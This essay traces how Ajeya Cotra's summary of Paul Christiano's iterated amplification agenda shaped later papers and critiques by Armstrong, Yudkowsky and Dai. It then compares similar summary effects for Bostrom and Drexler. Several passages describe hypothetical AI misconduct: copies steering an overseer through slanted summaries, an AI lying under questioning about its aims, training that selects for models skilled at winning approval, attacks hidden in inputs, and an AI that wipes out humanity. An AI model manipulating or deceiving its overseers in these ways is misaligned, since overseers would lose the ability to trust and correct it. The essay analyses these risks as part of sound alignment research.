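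The capability gap between the amplified system and the new model is part of what is supposed to keep the scheme safe. In Zhu's description, the amplified system rewards the new model for good actions and for explaining them clearly. Detailed checks take a lot of resources, so the amplified system makes them at random and punishes the model severely if an explanation looks subversive. Because it is more capable than the model, it should be able to see through any plan the model could devise. A new model that behaved exactly as the amplified system would have, only faster, would be as capable as the system auditing it.

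Even in AlphaGo Zero, the distilled network plays far worse than the full program with search. Cotra wrote that the network achieves "comparable performance" to the search while avoiding the expensive computation. But by the ratings Ord reported, the network alone was more than 2,100 points below the program with search, and at that difference the weaker side practically never wins.

Ji and colleagues repeat the idea in a milder form. Besides having A[0] mirror H's decisions, they write that in each later round the agents "mimic" the strengthened human-machine system. The wording is close to Cotra's and may well come from her, but anyone might use "mimic" to describe a model that learns from examples, and the word doesn't imply a perfect copy. It is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the nearly human A[0].

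### Is the distill step imitation?

Cotra never says that the training has to be imitation, and lists other narrow techniques. But she introduces the core idea as retraining the model "to imitate those better decisions", suggests imitation for A[0], and illustrates the cycle with AlphaGo Zero. That illustration is also simplified. AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to suggest moves and estimate who will win and, as one reader pointed out, has no separate network for choosing moves.

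Zhu's FAQ calls it "a common misconception" that the agenda consists only of running an aligned assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating, much as AlphaGo Zero improves its network. Zhu grants that this captures a key idea about how capability grows, but it leaves out the parts meant to keep the model aligned. In his account, imitation mostly gives each new model a starting point, and most of the assurance that it is aligned comes from reinforcement learning in which the amplified system helps set the rewards. Further training makes the model robust, for example by having teams search for situations in which it might act against its operators.

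The omission matters for anyone deciding what to work on. Someone who pictures repeated imitation will worry, like the questioner in Zhu's FAQ, about losing small details over a hundred rounds of copying. According to Zhu, Christiano was spending most of his time in 2018 on the problem of getting an AI to describe its own reasoning, whatever that reasoning is, in terms its overseer can understand. Cotra's post doesn't mention that problem. Zhu didn't blame the post for the misconception, though, and the same FAQ recommends it as the introduction to the agenda.

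A year later Wei Dai, who had discussed the agenda with Christiano at length, published a *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. Under the heading "distill ≈ RL", where RL is reinforcement learning, Dai wrote that summaries of IDA often describe the distill step as supervised learning, whereas Christiano and others working on IDA usually had RL in mind. The difference matters, according to the next entry, because a model trained with RL pursues whatever the reward measures, which may not match what people want. Dai thought the existing literature on IDA had left out this problem, and suspected that other training methods might have similar ones.

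Dai didn't name any summary, and his correction is open to dispute. A commenter still felt confused by it because Christiano had said, in an essay on combining reinforcement learning with imitation, that he would prefer to design schemes around the combination. Zhu's FAQ also describes a mixture. "Distill ≈ RL" may therefore be a simplification in the opposite direction. Another commenter under the list described the same confusion as Rice's, having once thought that the AI would be "basically human-level" after the first distillation.

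### How much of this is Cotra's doing?

The misconception about imitation in Zhu's FAQ is weak evidence of influence from Cotra's post. The October paper's experiments used supervised learning throughout, and Christiano and colleagues described their method as "very similar" to AlphaZero. They listed supervised learning among their simplifications, but a reader who studied the experiments and skipped that list would form the same misconception without having seen the post.

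Imitation is also a legitimate version of the scheme. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists it as a separate proposal called "imitative amplification". The model learns to imitate its own amplified version, and in the limit it approaches what Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an enormous tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another. Because it contains only humans, its alignment depends on who they are and what policy they follow. Having a separate name for the imitation version lets critics attack it without claiming to have attacked everything Christiano proposed.

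Christiano's terms were also changing while people were trying to summarise his work. According to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, he began to use "alignment" for a narrower problem than other researchers did, later settled on "intent alignment", and still sometimes shortened it to "alignment". "Act-based agent" originally meant an AI that tries to take the same kind of action a human would, and came to mean one that satisfies a person's short-term preferences as they would be after long reflection. For a while he used "narrow preferences" and "short-term preferences" interchangeably, and then stopped. As one commenter understood it, he had never meant to introduce the term "narrow preferences" and used "narrow" only for a way of learning values. Cotra organises her whole introduction around the contrast between narrow and broad techniques, so the post depends on a word whose meaning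 even close readers of Christiano had to work out from his comments.

Some of the confusion isn't about Cotra's wording. Rice found that Cotra's post and the October paper conflict with a later document by Owain Evans and colleagues. In the post and the paper, a human splits up the tasks, while in the later document a model learns beforehand how to split them and the amplified system then runs without a human. With a human involved, amplification is mainly useful for producing examples of harder tasks. When it runs automatically, it can also produce far more examples than any human has time for.

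### How to recognise an inherited error

Scholars who work out how medieval manuscripts descend from one another look for shared mistakes that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately. For a summary of a research agenda, the same approach gives four conditions:

1. The later text departs from what the agenda's author wrote.
2. It departs in the same way as the summary, preferably also in details that could easily have been different, such as symbols or phrasing.
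3. Its writer had read the summary, which a citation, a footnote or the writer's own word can show.
4. Someone who had read only the original texts would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

The last condition is the easiest to forget. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who read only Christiano would describe the distill step as imitation. Finding that description in a later text would then at most double the odds that its writer had used Cotra, even if everyone who read Cotra described the step that way. If only one in fifty of those who read only Christiano would write that A[0] is nearly human-level, finding that claim could multiply the odds by up to fifty.

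| Claim | Christiano | Cotra's post | *AI Alignment* | Inherited from Cotra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A[0] is nearly human-level | Not required; he expects it to be better than people at some things and worse at others | Assumes it for the personal-assistant example | "Near-human-level proficiency", without the assumption | Yes: same symbol, a footnote to Cotra, and no such claim in the paper it credits |
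| The distilled model behaves as its overseer would | It should try to help H, whose ability is a rough upper limit | "Behaves as H would have behaved" | A[0] "mirrors" H's decisions, and later agents "mimic" the amplified system | Probably, but the wording is common |
| The distill step is imitation | A mixture with reinforcement learning; supervised learning in the 2018 experiments | Allows several techniques but explains the idea through imitation | Allows narrow reinforcement learning, but elsewhere contrasts reward modelling with IDA's "supervised or imitation learning" | Impossible to tell, because the 2018 paper could have produced it too |

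Similar wording alone doesn't show that a later text drew on Cotra's post. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* begins with a fairly smart human called Hannah, and the developer distils her competence at answering questions into a model. This resembles Cotra's A[0]. The guide doesn't list Cotra's post separately, but it does recommend Christiano's forum series, which contains the post. Its writer might have followed Cotra, or might have thought that a human is the natural place to start.

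Several later texts avoided the error about A[0]. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) cites the October paper and describes iterated amplification as splitting a complex task into smaller problems that "weak AIs" can solve. Mukobi's 2022 explainer, *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI [Re-Explained]*, is openly a summary of Cotra's summary but does not repeat the error. Its opening example is a friend who helps to write novels and isn't "even a decent author". Ji and colleagues cite this explainer when they discuss Gato, a DeepMind model that performs many different tasks, so their own references included a better description of the starting point.

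*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which presents DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, includes a conversation about iterated amplification. A user asked whether the system would get slower and slower with each iteration, and Sparrow replied that it would not, because every new AI takes less time to build than the last. Sparrow gave the wrong reason. The system stays fast because the distill step trains a fast model to replace the slow amplified system. Sparrow supported its answer with a passage from LessWrong's reference entry on the topic, which correctly has the process begin with "weak aligned AIs". Neither that passage nor Cotra's post contains the mistake about speed, so Sparrow seems to have introduced it.

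## What happens when critics argue with the summary?

On 27 March 2018, just over three weeks after Cotra's post, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* on LessWrong. He said he was basing his understanding of Christiano's method mainly on a single post, which he linked. That post was Cotra's: he copied her second and third conditions word for word, and an early commenter called his source "Ajeya's article".

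Yudkowsky relied only partly on a summary. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in May 2018, draws on his long conversations with Christiano as well as on ALBA and Cotra's post. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising his "own, potentially straw misunderstanding" of the proposal. In his replies, Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but not with his account of what Christiano currently believed.

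One critic relied on the summary and another could also question the author, which makes it possible to sort their objections. Some apply only to Cotra's wording, some to Christiano's ideas in any wording, and a few only to things Cotra left out.

### Aligned at what?

Armstrong mainly objected that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, but it may not be if it gains that power. He wrote T[n] for the tasks that the model A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose from. If A[n] is aligned when it works on T[n] with the policies in P[n], a developer can probably ensure that its successor, A[n+1], would be aligned within those same limits. But A[n+1] will attempt more tasks and have more policies to choose from, so it has to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which is a different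 and much harder requirement.

This objection works against Cotra's post, where two of the three conditions use the phrase and neither specifies the tasks. Christiano's definition avoids the problem as stated. When a critic raised nearly the same objection to ALBA, Christiano answered that an aligned agent tries its best to do what people want, and can keep doing so when the tasks change. He added that a trained system might still generalise catastrophically to situations it had never met. The critic replied that this probably summed up the whole objection. So Armstrong's underlying worry applies to Christiano's approach too, despite the better definition.

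### The missing idea of corrigibility

Armstrong then imagined a late stage in which H works with many copies of a very capable A[N] on something of immense importance. H can't follow the details, so the copies summarise the information and predict what each policy would lead to. They can push H towards any decision without lying, just by choosing how to phrase their summaries. If they all share a bias, they don't need to conspire either. Where H's values are vague or contradictory, the process will settle them more or less at random.

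Wei Dai replied that Cotra had unfortunately not mentioned corrigibility, which he considered central to how the scheme should achieve alignment. A corrigible AI tries to help its user and keep the user in control, so on this account the models don't pursue a copy of H's values. The hope is that corrigibility tolerates errors better. A model with slightly wrong values has a reason to manipulate H into accepting them, whereas a model trying to keep H in control would have to go more seriously wrong before it did that. Dai acknowledged that this advantage might not be real.

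Armstrong then read Christiano's own posts on corrigibility, and two weeks after his first critique he published a second, *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In one example, an ageing billionaire who is dividing his estate among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums. The valet could steer the decision by choosing which pictures go on top, so he should presumably pick a representative selection. The right choice is less clear if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness but the valet knows he also likes flattery, or if the billionaire wants to decide as he would have in his prime but has a false picture of what he was like then. Forbidding particular tricks won't help if an AI can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that a powerful corrigible AI would have to work out what people truly value, which is the problem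 that corrigibility was meant to avoid.

This time Christiano answered. He agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely, but he suggested a test. The user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it hides this, further questions will force it to tell increasingly elaborate lies, which is a far more blatant failure than slightly misunderstanding what the user wanted.

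Armstrong thought the test relied heavily on the AI's answers, which can mislead even when they are truthful. Dai described an AI that openly offers to discuss whether the user should change their values and argues honestly, but from a biased understanding of moral philosophy. The user could ask any number of questions, find nothing wrong and still end up convinced of something false. Christiano agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't solve this problem, but considered it a lower priority.

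Armstrong's original objection about the ministers addressed a scheme without its main safety idea. In response to the second critique, which addressed Christiano's scheme, Christiano made a concession and proposed a test. Critics are still working on the same point. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument that a corrigible agent prefers to build other agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself. The post calls the "basin of attraction" idea behind much alignment research misleading. According to that idea, engineers can keep finding and fixing an AI's faults because the AI doesn't interfere.

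### Two objections that needed no correction, or a different one

Armstrong also worried about selection. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The distill step then trains A[n+1] to quickly produce plans that H will accept. After a few rounds, the models may have become extremely good at getting H's approval, although nobody wanted that and no copy began with that goal. Checking for corrupted models might likewise only favour models that look uncorrupted.

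This applies to both versions. Cotra requires an amplify step that "reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimization" but doesn't describe one. In *Prize for probable problems*, a post from spring 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His list of obstacles that might "totally kill" it included errors and malign optimisation that grow through amplification.

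Armstrong was least sure of his last objection, that anyone who had solved all these problems could program a safe AI directly and wouldn't need IDA. He could imagine stopping at a modest level, say Amplify(H, A[10]), and having that system work on the remaining problems. But he wrote that people didn't generally present the approach that way, and that he would have written "a very different post" if they had. A commenter who had been working with Ought for a few months answered that this was one of Andreas Stuhlmüller's main ideas for IDA at Ought. Cotra's post, which presents the loop as a route to an AI far more capable than the best humans, doesn't mention this possibility.

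### Does a system of aligned parts stay aligned?

Yudkowsky's first challenge starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for one day and pass along one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If the bureaucracy understands something that none of its members do, it isn't obvious how their good intentions would govern what it does with that understanding.

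As a test case, he proposed agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but no more. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus, without blindly running a larger program that none of them understands.

Cotra argues that because each copy of A[0] still makes each decision as a human assistant would, "we can hope" that the whole system preserves alignment. This is very close to the inference from aligned parts to an aligned whole that Yudkowsky called a straw assertion, although Cotra also lists the conclusion among the things that have to be true for IDA to work. Christiano rejected the inference, replying that systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures inside them. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed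 that aligned agents could still jointly carry out misaligned optimisation, which would put him "back to square one".

So the objection defeats the argument in Cotra's example but only challenges Christiano to show that his plan is possible. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and that experiments could settle it. In the comments, somebody who shared Yudkowsky's doubts accepted that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could plausibly replace one scientist thinking for a year. But the commenter doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do so, unless they behaved like transistors in a machine that none of them understood.

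An even shorter summary then caused another dispute. Rohin Shah condensed this exchange for his Alignment Newsletter and gave Christiano's reply as "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A reader who found this quoted under Yudkowsky's post accused Christiano of "willful blindness" for claiming to have removed the pressure. Christiano asked where he had made that claim. In his original reply, a few screens further up the same page, he had written "My goal is to", and Shah had presented this goal as a fact. Christiano said three kinds of harmful pressure still worried him, including patterns of thought that spread from person to person within the system.

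### AlphaGo and the missing scoreboard

Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo is a poor model for amplification because a precise outside measure of who won keeps the program aimed at winning. He asked readers to imagine a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump to where the first would be after 100 steps, runs the second network for another 200, and so on. If the first network can't improve indefinitely by running longer, the process stalls, and there is no outside score to reveal the stall.

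The objection applies to Cotra's post because she built her explanation on AlphaGo Zero, but it applied first to Christiano, who had called the program "a nice proof-of-concept" of a promising alignment strategy in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He replied to Yudkowsky that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, and that this is good enough because he expects even people with little time to converge on adequate answers eventually. AlphaGo provides no evidence for that expectation, which is about human reasoning.

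A commenter in the prize thread suggested testing how much the analogy depends on Go. In AlphaZero, the counterpart of H is a fixed calculation that has access to the whole board, is always correct and takes no input from the model it is training. A researcher could remove those properties one at a time and see whether training becomes unstable. The October 2018 experiments did part of this by removing the outside score, but they kept an overseer that never made a mistake.

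### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky liked the idea in the proposal that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Ordinary training has what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a human avoids this problem because it has only the properties the human has.

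Imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats the Go master Shuusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would have to be extremely powerful, and someone would need to control it before the first round of IDA could begin. If the developer settles for an inexact copy, it matters a great deal how the copy differs from the person. Yudkowsky would accept an imitation of Christiano that was exactly like him except five IQ points duller, but not one that merely passed for human in conversation, because it could still hide anything that people can't detect.

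Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought it implausible and wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, who could tell when an action had a harmful side effect. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. A clumsy imitation might make many mistakes and still be safe, as long as it wasn't optimising for anything harmful.

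A reader of Cotra's post could easily think that the scheme needs exact copies. She describes imitation learning as training A to "exactly mimic" an expert, and her first condition is that the new model behaves as H would have. Yudkowsky's argument is very strong against that version, but against Christiano's it means that the oversight and the worst-case methods have to work, which Christiano accepted. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

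Yudkowsky also criticized an idea that appeared in neither text. Christiano had once suggested to him in conversation that one could train a million varied predictors and discard those caught making unfaithful predictions. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each of them a person thinking for a day, and that the system would need about a million times more resources. By the time Yudkowsky wrote this, Christiano had become pessimistic about the idea and preferred other methods. Because he had talked with Christiano, Yudkowsky was responding to an outdated version of the agenda that Cotra's readers never saw.

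### The weak points a summary can hide

Armstrong had "no real objections" to the distill step. He said only that it might introduce small errors and that whether it works seemed more an empirical question than a theoretical one. Cotra gives readers little reason to question the step, because she says only that the developer uses "narrow and safe techniques." Yet Yudkowsky spent most of his critique on it, and Christiano had made the agenda depend on two unsolved problems within it.

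The assistant example also makes it easy to miss that a large team of copies of A[0] might not be competent, because it presents A[0] as nearly human. Yudkowsky had understood from Christiano that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average person and would work for only a day. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would ever invent the wheel. A reader who knew only Cotra's post would be unlikely to think of this objection, because her condition on human ability gives H unlimited time and memory.

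Christiano's prize is the best evidence of what critics were missing. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, and $3,000 to the commenter Eric Langlois for an argument about security amplification. Security amplification is meant to make a system harder to attack by showing each participant only a tiny part of any input, in some versions fewer than 100 bits, so that no message is long enough to corrupt anyone. Langlois argued that the participants together might still carry out whatever program an attacker had hidden in the input, and that their narrow view could make the attack harder to notice. Cotra's post mentions neither corrigibility nor security amplification. The remaining $2,000 went to a post by the user William_S for clearly explaining a design constraint that should make people less optimistic. Christiano classed the post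 as "summarizing/clarifying", so a summary can also reveal a weak point.

Somebody had linked to Armstrong's first critique in the prize thread, but it didn't win. Armstrong objected that a copy can't know whether its small task is harmless without knowing the wider context. For example, whether an AI driving someone to an important meeting may run over a pigeon depends on whether it is the last passenger pigeon. This objection was close to Dai's subject.

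In another discussion of the agenda, a commenter said that a simplified picture of the approach, in which people think for a day and see whatever they like, can mislead readers in two ways. They may miss the subtler problems and feel optimistic, or they may wrongly attack the approach for ignoring those problems altogether. A reply pointed out that Christiano himself had described the approach this way at first, before he introduced security amplification in October 2016. Cotra's H, who sees the client's whole life and hands out errands, belongs to the simpler picture. She didn't invent that picture, though relying on it is an omission on her part.

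Unearned optimism is probably the worse of the two failures. An unfair attack tends to provoke a correction, as Armstrong's did within days, but nobody complains that a critic has overlooked a problem. One commenter under the prize announcement worried that the version without restricted inputs "looks plausibly safe on its face", and that policymakers under military or economic pressure might therefore deploy it before its real problems were solved.

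### When a critic may rely on the summary

Critics have a good reason to start with Cotra's summary. Yudkowsky complained of "a lot of free variables" in Christiano's proposal. Christiano's answer to each objection met it but, as far as Yudkowsky could tell, made some other difficulty worse. Yudkowsky could find no setting of the variables that made the whole scheme work. Christiano thanked him for arguing against so many alternatives, and admitted in the prize announcement that his own ideas "have not been articulated clearly". A summary settles some of the variables. It has a named overseer, a starting model and a list of conditions, so a critic can at least say which condition fails.

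The drawback is that the result covers only that setting. Yudkowsky avoided this by using a symbol, D, for the most important variable, which is how imperfect an imitation is allowed to be. He then listed what would have to be true of D-imperfect copies, and of D-imperfect copies of systems made from such copies, before he took a practical interest. Developers must be able to build them before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world. The copies must keep the goodness of the people they imitate, and together they must be capable enough to matter. Someone must also be able to trust the AI that does the imitating, or else get reliable results from untrusted AIs with a tolerable slowdown, more like 20-fold than a millionfold. Christiano can then say which of these conditions he thinks hold for the value of D he has in mind, whatever it is.

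Most critics won't go to that much trouble, and they don't have to. They can fairly criticise a summary as a summary, because a bad argument in it can mislead the students and funders who read it. They can also fairly use it as evidence of the agenda, provided that they name it and check the author's own texts for the particular claim they are attacking. Armstrong named his summary, so Dai could tell him at once what it had left out. If he had also looked up what Christiano meant by "aligned", he might have written his second critique first. Christiano hosted the post on his own blog, which gave Armstrong some excuse for not looking further. A critic who wants to conclude that the whole agenda fails has less of an excuse, because that conclusion depends on every version of the agenda.

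A critic can also restate an objection in the author's terms and check whether it still holds. Langlois argued that if the final model is aligned with H, it and every model before it must contain H's values in some form, and asked why one shouldn't train a model on those values directly and skip the amplification. Another commenter replied that the early models learn corrigibility, not values. Langlois answered that the same argument applies to corrigibility. In the next reply, the writer, apparently Christiano, no longer treated this as a misunderstanding. He explained that the distill step starts from a powerful aligned overseer, and agreed that amplification would be unnecessary if anyone could train a powerful corrigible model without one.

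## Has the same thing happened to other alignment agendas?

This has partly happened in two other well-known cases, where a summary replaced the original for one audience or on one point, but not elsewhere. Tim Urban's blog posts on superintelligence became a common introduction for the general public, but researchers kept quoting Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. A definition from Rohin Shah's short summary of a long report by Eric Drexler now appears on a reference site as Drexler's usage. But academic papers still cite Drexler's report, and at least one quotes a passage on a topic that Shah left out.

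### Bostrom's book and Urban's blog posts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what might happen once machines become far more capable than people. According to his orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence can have more or less any goal, so a very capable AI need not have good goals. He also argues that many goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, and that pursuing these could bring an AI into conflict with people. The book describes a problem and several ways of approaching it, so it is broader than most research agendas.

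In January 2015 Tim Urban covered the subject in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part series on his popular blog Wait But Why. Bostrom's book has more than 300 pages. Urban's series has 23,532 words, according to *AI Revolution*, a Product Hunt page by someone who made a shortened version because he found the series important but long. Urban also relies on surveys of experts and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, so the series isn't a summary of Bostrom alone.

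It spread quickly. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. In June, Guan (2015) recommended them as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later recorded the first post for its podcast of course readings.

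Muehlhauser liked the posts and agreed with most of them. But in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) he quoted about 30 passages and commented on each, and many of his comments are corrections. One concerns when AI might match people across the board, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bostrom had written that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Urban told readers that the median expert thinks it "more likely than not that we'll have AGI 25 years from now", which meant 2040. Muehlhauser pointed out that this figure combined several surveys, and that most respondents in some of them were not AI scientists. The most-cited living AI scientists gave 2050. He didn't think the ten-year difference mattered much, and it probably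 doesn't. Losing Bostrom's wide range matters more, because a reader is more likely to remember a single year.

A second correction concerns Urban's main example, Turry, an AI whose task is to write notes in convincing handwriting and which ends up wiping out humanity. Urban wrote that Turry "started as Friendly AI" and at some point turned unfriendly. Muehlhauser replied that a friendly AI, as researchers used the term, doesn't turn unfriendly, and that an AI that becomes dangerous later was unfriendly all along but too weak to do harm. Urban made nearly the same point much later in the post. But a reader who remembers only the first version may conclude that developers should watch for the moment when a good system goes bad. On Muehlhauser's account there is no such moment, and developers can infer little from a weak system's good behaviour about how it will behave once it is strong.

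Urban also wrote that most current models for reaching AGI have the AI get there by improving itself. Muehlhauser answered, "They do? Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, and self-improvement to take AI most or all of the way from AGI to superintelligence. Urban described the worried thinkers as nervous and tense, but Muehlhauser reported that many of them were 65 to 85 percent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

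Not all of these corrections were lasting or convincing. When Urban stated that scientists had emulated a flatworm's brain, Muehlhauser replied only "No we haven't", and in 2020 a reader who had found the video persuasive was still asking why not. Muehlhauser had also argued that most early designs for AGI probably couldn't be made safe, whatever goals their developers gave them. In 2017 he reworded that paragraph and added a note that the view was contentious, naming Christiano among the relative optimists.

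Urban also received credit for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Santa Cruz Works' *AI News*, a short introduction on the website of a Californian technology group, attributes the definition to Urban, although Bostrom had used that wording in the late 1990s and Urban's post credits him with it.

Researchers continued to use the book itself. Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites *Superintelligence* throughout his 2019 report and quotes it by page number when he disagrees with it. Muehlhauser's reply is the most detailed criticism of the posts, and he treats the mistakes in them as Urban's. None of the recommendations above came from Bostrom. So Urban's series was a canonical introduction for the public, but specialists who referred to Bostrom's argument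 still meant the book.

### Drexler's report and Shah's summary

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. Companies already build AI systems for particular tasks, such as translation and speech recognition, and AI research is also a collection of tasks. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, and progress can accelerate without any one system rewriting itself. Some of the resulting services would develop new ones, and together they could do whatever a general AI could do, although no single system would have to do everything. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. On his account, people could use these services to build self-modifying agents but have little reason to, and the services could also help guard against such agents.

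The original is hard to read. Drexler wrote it as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, then joined them into a 210-page report with 40 numbered sections. He admitted in the preface that his descriptions of basic concepts had shifted over those years, and that he had made "only a modest effort to harmonize terminology". To help people who wouldn't read all of it, he gave every section its own summary and worded the table of contents to read as an overview. Even so, Scott Alexander complained in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* that the claims "start sounding the same after a while".

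Shah's summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, appeared on 8 January 2019 and takes about five minutes to read. Shah concentrated on the earlier chapters, which he found more important for understanding the model, and labelled his opinions as his own. When habryka promoted the post on LessWrong, he called it the best existing summary of and commentary on the report. Another reader thanked Shah on behalf of people who don't want to read 200 pages. Shah later explained that he had read the report three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it.

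### How a typical feature became a definition

Shah defines a service as an AI system which "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". In a comment under the post, he calls this "my definition". Drexler uses nearly the same words in his conclusions, where he mentions services that are "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", but he adds in brackets that this is typical of services. When he explains the term itself, he calls services "tasks performed to serve a client".

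Shah's version differs from Drexler's in two ways. Drexler mostly uses "service" to mean a task, though he sometimes uses it for the system too, and one of his main recommendations is to think about tasks and leave open which systems carry them out. Shah defines a service as a system. The second difference matters more for safety. Drexler says services are typically bounded, so somebody has to check whether a particular one is. Shah makes them bounded by definition, which lets a reader conclude without checking that a service won't make long-term plans or try to gather resources.

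Shah's summary contains roughly that argument. A service works on a bounded task, so it will not run a long-term planning process, and so it will lack the dangerous intermediate goals that Bostrom described, unless they are useful within the time it has. Drexler also thought such goals would only hinder a bounded service, but in the same sentence he warned that the organisations or AI agents using the services might well pursue them. The summary leaves out that warning, though it does say that a system of services could start to behave like an agent. It also says that CAIS "suggests that we will not have AGI agents", whereas Drexler headed one section with the claim that CAIS could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

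Wei Dai soon challenged the definition in the comments, asking why somebody couldn't build a dangerous agent by connecting a few services. Shah suggested splitting a long-term task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor, which carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he expected the combination to have no dangerous intermediate goals. Dai replied that if the plan maker were told to cure cancer, a one-hour limit wouldn't stop it from producing a plan that involved deceiving people or killing everybody. Shah agreed that he had "definitely said the wrong thing there". He now said the goals would be in the plan rather than in the service that writes it, and he thought people could deal with them more easily there.

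Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, objected that Drexler would consider such a plan maker too dangerous and want people to divide "cure cancer" into narrower tasks. After rereading, he revised this, saying Drexler seemed to imagine that senior human decision makers would have access to a strategic planning service and would probably restrict who else could use it. Shah answered that a plan maker counts as a service under his definition, and that he had tried to use words as Drexler does but couldn't know exactly what Drexler meant.

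Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter doubted that AI police services could match police agents. Dai agreed, "especially since 'service' is by definition bounded and agent is not". Dai had read drafts of the report before it was public and could quote it by section, but here he relied on Shah's definition, which was natural enough in a comment on Shah's post.

### The definition changes owner

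The clearest case of inherited wording is LessWrong's reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)*. It repeats Shah's definition of "AI service" almost word for word and presents it as the term's meaning in the context of Drexler's report. The edit history shows that earlier versions copied the definition along with the sentences around it, labeled them "from this summary", and gave Shah's post as the source. Later editors shortened the passage and dropped the label. The entry still links to Shah's post for readers who want a summary, but doesn't credit him with the definition. The entry was last edited in January 2025, six years after the post.

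This could have happened without any editor being careless. Each change made the entry shorter or tidier, but together they turned a correctly credited quotation into a claim about what Drexler meant. In the terms used for Cotra's summary, the content replaced the original, while the citation still names the original's author. A reader who searches the report for the definition will find the phrase in Drexler's conclusions, with "typical" attached.

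*Delegated agents in practice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is weaker evidence. It credits Drexler with the idea that AGI may develop through services that "complete bounded tasks in bounded time", but this could have come from Shah or from Drexler's conclusions. The forum's reference entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, by contrast, doesn't contain the bounded definition. It quotes Drexler's abstract, in which agents are one class of products that provide services, and then describes services as systems whose set of capabilities keeps expanding.

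### Papers that kept to the report

In academic papers, the summary did not replace Drexler's report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) cites Drexler and diagrams his model, in which the output of one service becomes the input of another. In the paper's example, different services supply a world model, a planner and a decision maker. Shah's summary has no such example. The paper does describe each service as having limited resources and a short-term goal, which is close to Shah's definition but also to Drexler's remark about what is typical.

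*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) also discusses CAIS. The paper is mainly about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one its developers trained it on. It presents CAIS as both a description of how superintelligent systems will develop and advice on how best to develop them. Drexler devotes a section to this distinction between description and advice. Shah's post doesn't draw it, although Shah does in a comment. The paper then adds its own criticism, that a service which builds other services might itself be a mesa-optimiser, so dividing the work among services doesn't remove the problem.

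*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) has the best evidence of someone reading Drexler directly rather than relying on Shah's summary. It quotes Drexler's argument that the orthogonality thesis weakens Bostrom's point about shared intermediate goals, because if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve goals for which gathering resources is useless. Shah's summary doesn't mention the orthogonality thesis.

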